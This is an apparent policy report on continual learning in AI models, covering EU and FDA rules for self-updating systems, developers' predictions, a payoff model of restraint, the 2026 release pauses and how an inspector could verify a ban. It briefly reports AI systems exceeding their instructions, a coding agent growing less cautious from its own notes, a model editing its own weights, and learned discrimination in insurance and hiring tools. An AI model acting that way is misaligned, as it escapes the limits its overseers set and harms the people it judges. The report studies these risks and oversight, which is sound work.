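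### A diagnostic agent that updates every week

Suppose a company sells software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, and wants to retrain it every week on photographs whose diagnoses a specialist has since confirmed. In Europe the company would also have to follow the separate regulation on medical devices, but the main duties relating to learning would be as follows.

| | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | FDA, with an authorised plan |
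|---|---|---|
| What the company must foresee | The changes and their effect on performance, in the documentation for the first assessment | Each planned change, the method for making it and its risks |
| What it must test | Whether the software still complies, including its accuracy and any feedback loops | Whether each update meets the criteria in the protocol |
| What it must log | Events during use and data on performance | Each change, its test results and any failures |
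| What it must report | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, normally within 30 days |
| What requires a new review | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | A significant change outside the plan, or a new intended use |

The company could plan to retrain the same network on new photographs from the same types of camera. It could promise not to release any update with a sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it flags) below 87%. Using the network to detect a second disease would be a new purpose and would need a new review.

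Frequent updates also make a promise like this harder to keep. Suppose the company tests each update on new cases, and sets the pass mark so that a model with a true sensitivity just below 87% would pass only 5% of the time. If every candidate were that poor, the chance that at least one would pass during the year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

With four updates a year, the chance of at least one wrong pass would be about 19%. To bring the yearly risk down to 5% with weekly updates, the company would have to cut the chance of a wrong pass to about 0.1% per test, which requires many more test cases. Most candidates would be better than these figures assume, but weekly updates still need much stricter tests than quarterly ones. Reusing the same test cases every week would be cheaper, but the company would gradually select models that happened to do well on those cases.

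A plan can also work as intended and still cause trouble in another product. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. A second system uses this score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems now receive different scores from those they were tested with, so they may perform worse although nobody has changed them. Neither regime has an obvious answer to this, and the problem would get worse if several of the systems were learning at once.

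A hiring agent that updated every week would face similar duties in Europe from December 2027, but the provider would assess it without a notified body. To test for bias, the provider might need data on applicants' ethnicity or health. The Digital Omnibus allows this if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be good enough, and requires the provider to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. If a later update introduced a new bias, the provider might have to collect the data again.

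### Users who change the model

Both regimes depend on a provider that can describe future changes and test for them. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that rules of this kind will come under strain if models change through use. The first problem is that regulators often treat a model as a finished product with fixed abilities. They may select models for regulation by the computing power used in training, or rely on an audit before release. If a laboratory's ordinary work gradually taught a model to help make biological weapons, neither the original computing power nor the original audit would reveal the danger. The second problem is that there could be as many models as users.

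The other problem is that control would move away from AI developers, who are convenient targets for regulation because they both build the models and understand them best. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company then adapts the developer's model for the insurance industry. Over time, an insurance agent using the tool unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but was probably the person least able to detect it. The software company chose to bring a general tool into a field with its own risks.

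His first concern applies strongly to the rules for general-purpose models. The one-third test would miss nearly all learning driven by users. SB 53, a California law on the largest models, counts the computing power a developer uses for later training, but a user's gradual changes would barely affect the total. CERRE finds a related gap in systems such as general chatbots, which have no initial assessment to measure changes against.

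The concern is weaker for high-risk systems and medical devices, because the exception in Article 43(4) and the FDA's plans are meant to let a product change after approval. They work when the provider can describe the learning in advance, as with the retina software, which has one task and gives answers that specialists can check. Patel wants an agent that learns whatever its job turns out to require, and nobody could list those lessons before the first sale. Wilf-Townsend's objection is stronger for products that are closer to that kind of agent.

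The AI Act only partly resolves the insurance example. It lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, so the software company would be the provider of a high-risk system if its tool did either. Under the amended Article 25, the company would need a written agreement with the model's developer covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The main duties would then fall on the company that chose to let the tool learn from insurance agents, which seems right.

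But Article 25 also makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. CERRE finds a related provision ill-suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and learning through use raises the same difficulty. On a literal reading, an insurance agent who had taught the tool to discriminate might take on the provider's duties. The software company would no longer be the provider of that system, but would still have to supply documentation, disclose known faults and give access for testing. A more sensible reading is that a company that builds learning into a product is responsible for what the product learns in ordinary use, but the Commission or the courts will have to decide.

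The AI Act also leaves compensation largely to other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to learn after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable. This gives manufacturers a strong incentive to limit what their products can learn. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so an insurance client who suffered discrimination would have to rely on other law.

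Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, inspection of individual users' versions, and controls on how developers let their models change. In medicine, change control plans already provide such controls. He recognises that monitoring individual versions could threaten privacy. A hospital might want its own copy of a model so that no outsider sees its patients' records, but a regulator checking what that copy had learned could need to see some of them.

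### The price of learning under these rules

These rules all allow learning but make it more expensive, by an amount that depends on how predictable the changes are and how many versions the provider has to test. Suppose a new assessment costs €100,000 and takes three months, a plan adds €50,000 to the first assessment, and each weekly test costs €1,000. Without a plan, a year of weekly updates would cost €5.2 million in assessments, and the three-month wait for each one would make weekly updates impossible anyway. With a plan, the first year of updates would cost €102,000.

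If 200 hospitals each had their own weights, testing every version every week would cost €10.4 million a year, compared with €52,000 for one shared model. Automated tests would narrow the gap, and a regulator might accept tests on a sample of versions or strict limits on how far each could change. Auditing would still cost less with one shared model, but separate models would be better for privacy.

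The law also does not automatically favour notes over weights. The definition of substantial modification covers changes to the whole AI system, including more than its weights, and CERRE lists new data sources and revised instructions among the changes that may affect risk. If a hiring agent wrote itself a note to prefer applicants with no gaps in their employment, it could disadvantage women who had taken maternity leave, just as a change in the weights could. Notes are still easier to audit, but providers may be tempted to treat them as ordinary use and leave them out of the assessment.

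A transitional rule in the Digital Omnibus creates the clearest incentive to freeze a system. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027, leave it unchanged and sell it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. If it let the tool learn, it might lose the exemption. The amendment doesn't settle whether learning that was part of the original design counts as a change to that design.

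The rules also make it hard to learn from live tests as Cursor did. CERRE warns that testing a high-risk system this way once it is on the market might count as deploying a modified system, which would need a new assessment unless the first one had covered it. The Act does allow some testing under real conditions before release, with safeguards such as a registered plan and participants' informed consent.

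CERRE recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, but suggests that regulators could check periodically whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification. These checks would be a legal version of the Oxford group's drift bounds and would close the most obvious loophole in a system of weekly changes. CERRE acknowledges that they would add to compliance costs.

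For high-risk uses, the law steers providers towards scheduled updates with a narrow purpose and a record of every version. An open-ended learner would have difficulty qualifying for either exception, however much buyers wanted one. These rules are a minor obstacle in ordinary office work, where most of the demand that Patel describes would arise. A firm that wants its invoice agent to learn faces more risk from a privacy complaint or a bad update than from an AI regulator.

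## What developers predict, and whether they could agree to hold back

Outside high-risk uses, the law mostly leaves developers to decide whether their models learn after release. Several leading figures have predicted when such learning will become possible. As of early December 2026, the earliest of their deadlines was about four weeks away.

### Predictions checked against December 2026

Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest prediction. According to Transformer, he expected researchers to solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. On the public evidence, he was too early. Anthropic's autumn releases were ordinary named versions, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The learning that Anthropic sells to businesses consists of memories stored as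 text, and Google's sleep method is still research. On 2 December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the reasoning models companies use still don't learn continuously. The article profiles a start-up that sells a workaround, so its founders have a reason to stress the problem, but no leading laboratory has announced a product that contradicts them.

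Douglas could still claim to be right in two ways. He didn't define "satisfying", so someone who thinks good notes are enough might accept the memory products of 2026. A laboratory might also have solved the problem without releasing the result. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, so a laboratory can have a working result for a few months before releasing it.

| Who | When | Prediction | Falls due | Position in early December 2026 |
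|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution | End of 2026 | No public sign of it |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A "good chance" of a solution in a year or two | February 2027 to February 2028 | Not due |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Roughly even odds of an AI video editor as good as a person with six months in the job | February 2027 to February 2029 | Not due |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | 50% chance of flexible learning on the job | End of 2028 | Not due |
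| Patel | June 2025 | 50% chance of learning as well as a person in any white-collar job | 2032 | Not due |
| Patel | June 2025 | A broken early version first | No date | Arguably here |
| Sutskever | Late 2025 | Agreed with Patel that it is a major bottleneck | No date | Can't be checked yet |

Amodei's prediction about continual learning could come true without a model's weights ever changing. In an interview with Patel, he listed longer context windows among the ways to solve the problem, so he might reasonably call it solved if a model could keep months of work in one session. His earlier forecasts came true in a similarly limited sense. In 2023 he predicted that within three years people would struggle to tell a model from an educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had happened, but had expected such a model to automate much of white-collar work. Amodei also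 predicted that models would soon write 90% of code. He says they now do at Anthropic and at many of its customers, but calls this a very weak measure of how much of an engineer's job they can do.

Patel (2025) chose 2032 partly because OpenAI had released GPT-1 seven years before he wrote, and another seven years seemed long enough for somebody to find a method, even though he saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models. He also thought that the chance of a breakthrough in any given year would fall after 2030, because developers can't keep quadrupling their computing power every year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that AI would speed up AI research itself, so an advance due in 2032 at the normal pace might arrive in 2028. In his scenario, developers add a training run on fresh workplace data every week, then every day, and have a clumsy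 solution by early 2027. Greenblatt expects the opposite order to Patel, with AI probably automating AI research before it learns from experience as efficiently as the best people do.

Patel's prediction of a broken early version is the one that has most plausibly come true. Cursor's five-hour retraining of Composer was faster than the weekly runs in Kokotajlo's scenario, but the model learned nothing lasting about any one user. Trajectory's product is closer to a model that learns for a single firm. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, a customer connects an open model to its own applications, and the platform collects data on the model's performance and retrains it automatically. Customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it for contract analysis and company valuation. Trajectory had 18 employees at the time, so the early versions are coming from small companies at least as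 much as from the laboratories Patel had in mind.

Researchers disagree about how much work remains before models can learn on the job. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told an interviewer that the field was "three or four or five" big papers away. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but he has also co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, has a stricter standard. He told *Transformer* that a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out which problem it was solving, and learn the answer without overwriting old memories.

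An experiment in a November 2026 preprint falls far short of Liu's conditions. Researchers at Illinois and five other American universities gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and a pool of graded maths problems, but no training tools. In the best of eight reported sessions, the model's edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edits in five sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026).

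### Amodei's remark to Ross Douthat

In February 2026, the month he told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning, Amodei gave a reason to avoid it. New York Times columnist Ross Douthat had asked him how stable an AI agent's values would be with millions of copies interacting. Amodei replied that the agents have fixed weights, so their alignment is constant, which has made safety easier. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, doubted that it was necessary, and suggested that developers might make AI safe by not letting it learn continually. He remained sceptical of international treaties in general, but thought that one closing off a single path like this "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival".

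Amodei raised this idea in conversation and cautioned that nobody knows yet whether continual learning is needed. He also overstated how constant an agent with frozen weights is, since Shao's coding agent became much less cautious after reading its own notes. A treaty that barred only changes to the weights would not prevent such shifts in behavior.

Amodei hasn't turned the remark into a proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published nine months later, sets out five principles for American legislation, none of which is a limit on learning after release: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier.

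### When each developer waits for the other

A developer can consistently work on continual learning while wishing that nobody would release it, because it may expect a rival to release a model that learns and want to have one ready. In an invented example, developers A and B each choose whether to release a model that learns by updating its weights. Releasing one costs 6, which covers extra testing, serving and the expected damage from failures. If only one developer releases, it wins customers worth 4 and the other loses 9.

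The loss is larger than the gain because developers order data centres a year or two in advance. Amodei told Patel that if Anthropic bought computing power on the assumption of $1 trillion in revenue and earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue instead beat the forecast by the same amount, Anthropic would only be short of chips. If both developers release, neither wins customers from the other, and each ends up 6 worse off.

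| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −9, B: −2 |
| **A releases** | A: −2, B: −9 | A: −6, B: −6 |

If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (0 against −2). If B releases, A does better by releasing (−6 against −9). B faces the same choice, so each developer holds back only if it expects the other to. Both would prefer that both hold back (the top left corner), but once both have released, neither can gain by stopping alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats a similar argument that Anthropic has made about pauses in general, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing.

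If g is the gain from releasing alone, l the loss from being left behind and d the cost of releasing, developers match each other whenever

g < d < l

If the cost falls to 3, each developer releases whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back. Promises would fail in that case, and only an agreement with penalties would work. If the cost rises above 9, each holds back whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. New customers who would buy only a learning agent reduce the net cost of releasing, so strong demand for on-the-job learning pushes developers towards the case where promises fail. Memory already seems to be in that case, since the large vendors all sell it. Nobody knows the figures for learning in the weights.

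Even in the middle case, A has to decide how far it trusts B. If A thinks B will release with probability p, A should hold back only when

p < (d − g) ÷ (l − g)

which here is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. One rival that A trusts at 90% is well within the limit. With five such rivals, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and if a single release would do A the same damage, A should no longer wait. An agreement between two companies is therefore much easier to sustain than one across the whole industry.

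### The pauses of 2026

Developers held products back in 2026, sometimes without waiting for rivals. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, saying it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

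On 30 November Anthropic went further. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes a waiting period that Anthropic is also trying out. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

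None of these pauses was about continual learning. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to protect its weights from theft and improve alignment, and that it moved dozens of technical staff to that work, with more than 100 others to follow. OpenAI was worried about a model that exceeded its instructions. The waiting period is aimed at models that help build their successors, a practice that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links to a greater risk of people losing control.

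These cases are still useful evidence about restraint. In June, Anthropic promised to slow down only if every rival did the same, which is the behaviour in the payoff table. Its November delay had no such condition, so at least one developer will accept some disadvantage even if its rivals don't hold back. Rivals also copy measures that are easy to adopt. After Anthropic agreed in September to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same commitment.

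It is hard to judge how much the November delay set Anthropic back. Amodei argued that six weeks is "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks may now bring as much progress as about twelve did then. But investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Part of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, because a major index was adding the stock and funds that track the index had to buy it.

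A ban on continual learning would require more of developers than any of these pauses did. Anthropic postponed a model that it still intends to train, and it decides when to resume. A developer that gave up learning in the weights would have no date for starting to sell it, and buyers would still be frustrated at having to repeat corrections.

### What an inspector would have to find

The November pause was hard for outsiders to verify, even though a training run for a leading model is an enormous project. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The best outside evidence is the share prospectus Anthropic filed in October, which mentioned a delay of more than a month, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. Evaluators inside the companies should be able to see more, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s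 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Learning after release would be harder to spot than a delayed training run, since training one customer's adapter takes very little computing power.

An inspector with access to the servers could detect changes to the weights fairly easily by comparing a fingerprint of the running model with one of the tested checkpoint. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any number in the file does. The inspector would have to check each customer's adapter as well. Someone without access to the servers could only ask the model the same questions every week and compare the answers, and might mistake a change in the model's instructions for a breach of the agreement.

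A tester can easily check whether an AI agent has memory by telling it something on Monday and asking about it on Tuesday. But memory is hard to ban, because vendors already sell it openly and customers could keep an agent's notes on their own computers, where nobody inspecting the developer would look. Any realistic agreement would probably have to allow memory.

Frequent releases are the most awkward case, because a developer could promise never to deploy a model that learns during use and still train new versions on customers' work several times a day. Each version would stay fixed while people used it, as each version of Composer did. A minimum gap between releases would close this loophole. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a developer produces about 67 versions in 14 days and 432 in 90.

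Amodei's proposed waiting period wouldn't provide that gap as it stands. It begins when a significantly more capable model finishes training, so it would never begin for a model that keeps learning indefinitely. If the developer treated every update as a new model, each might improve too little to trigger the wait. The rule would have to compare each update with the last version that had completed the waiting period, as with the Oxford group's drift bounds.

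An agreement between the leading developers also wouldn't bind companies that retrain open models, as Trajectory's customers do. Buyers could then choose between a stronger model with frozen weights and a weaker one that learned their work. If enough of them chose the weaker one, the developers would have more to gain from breaking the agreement.
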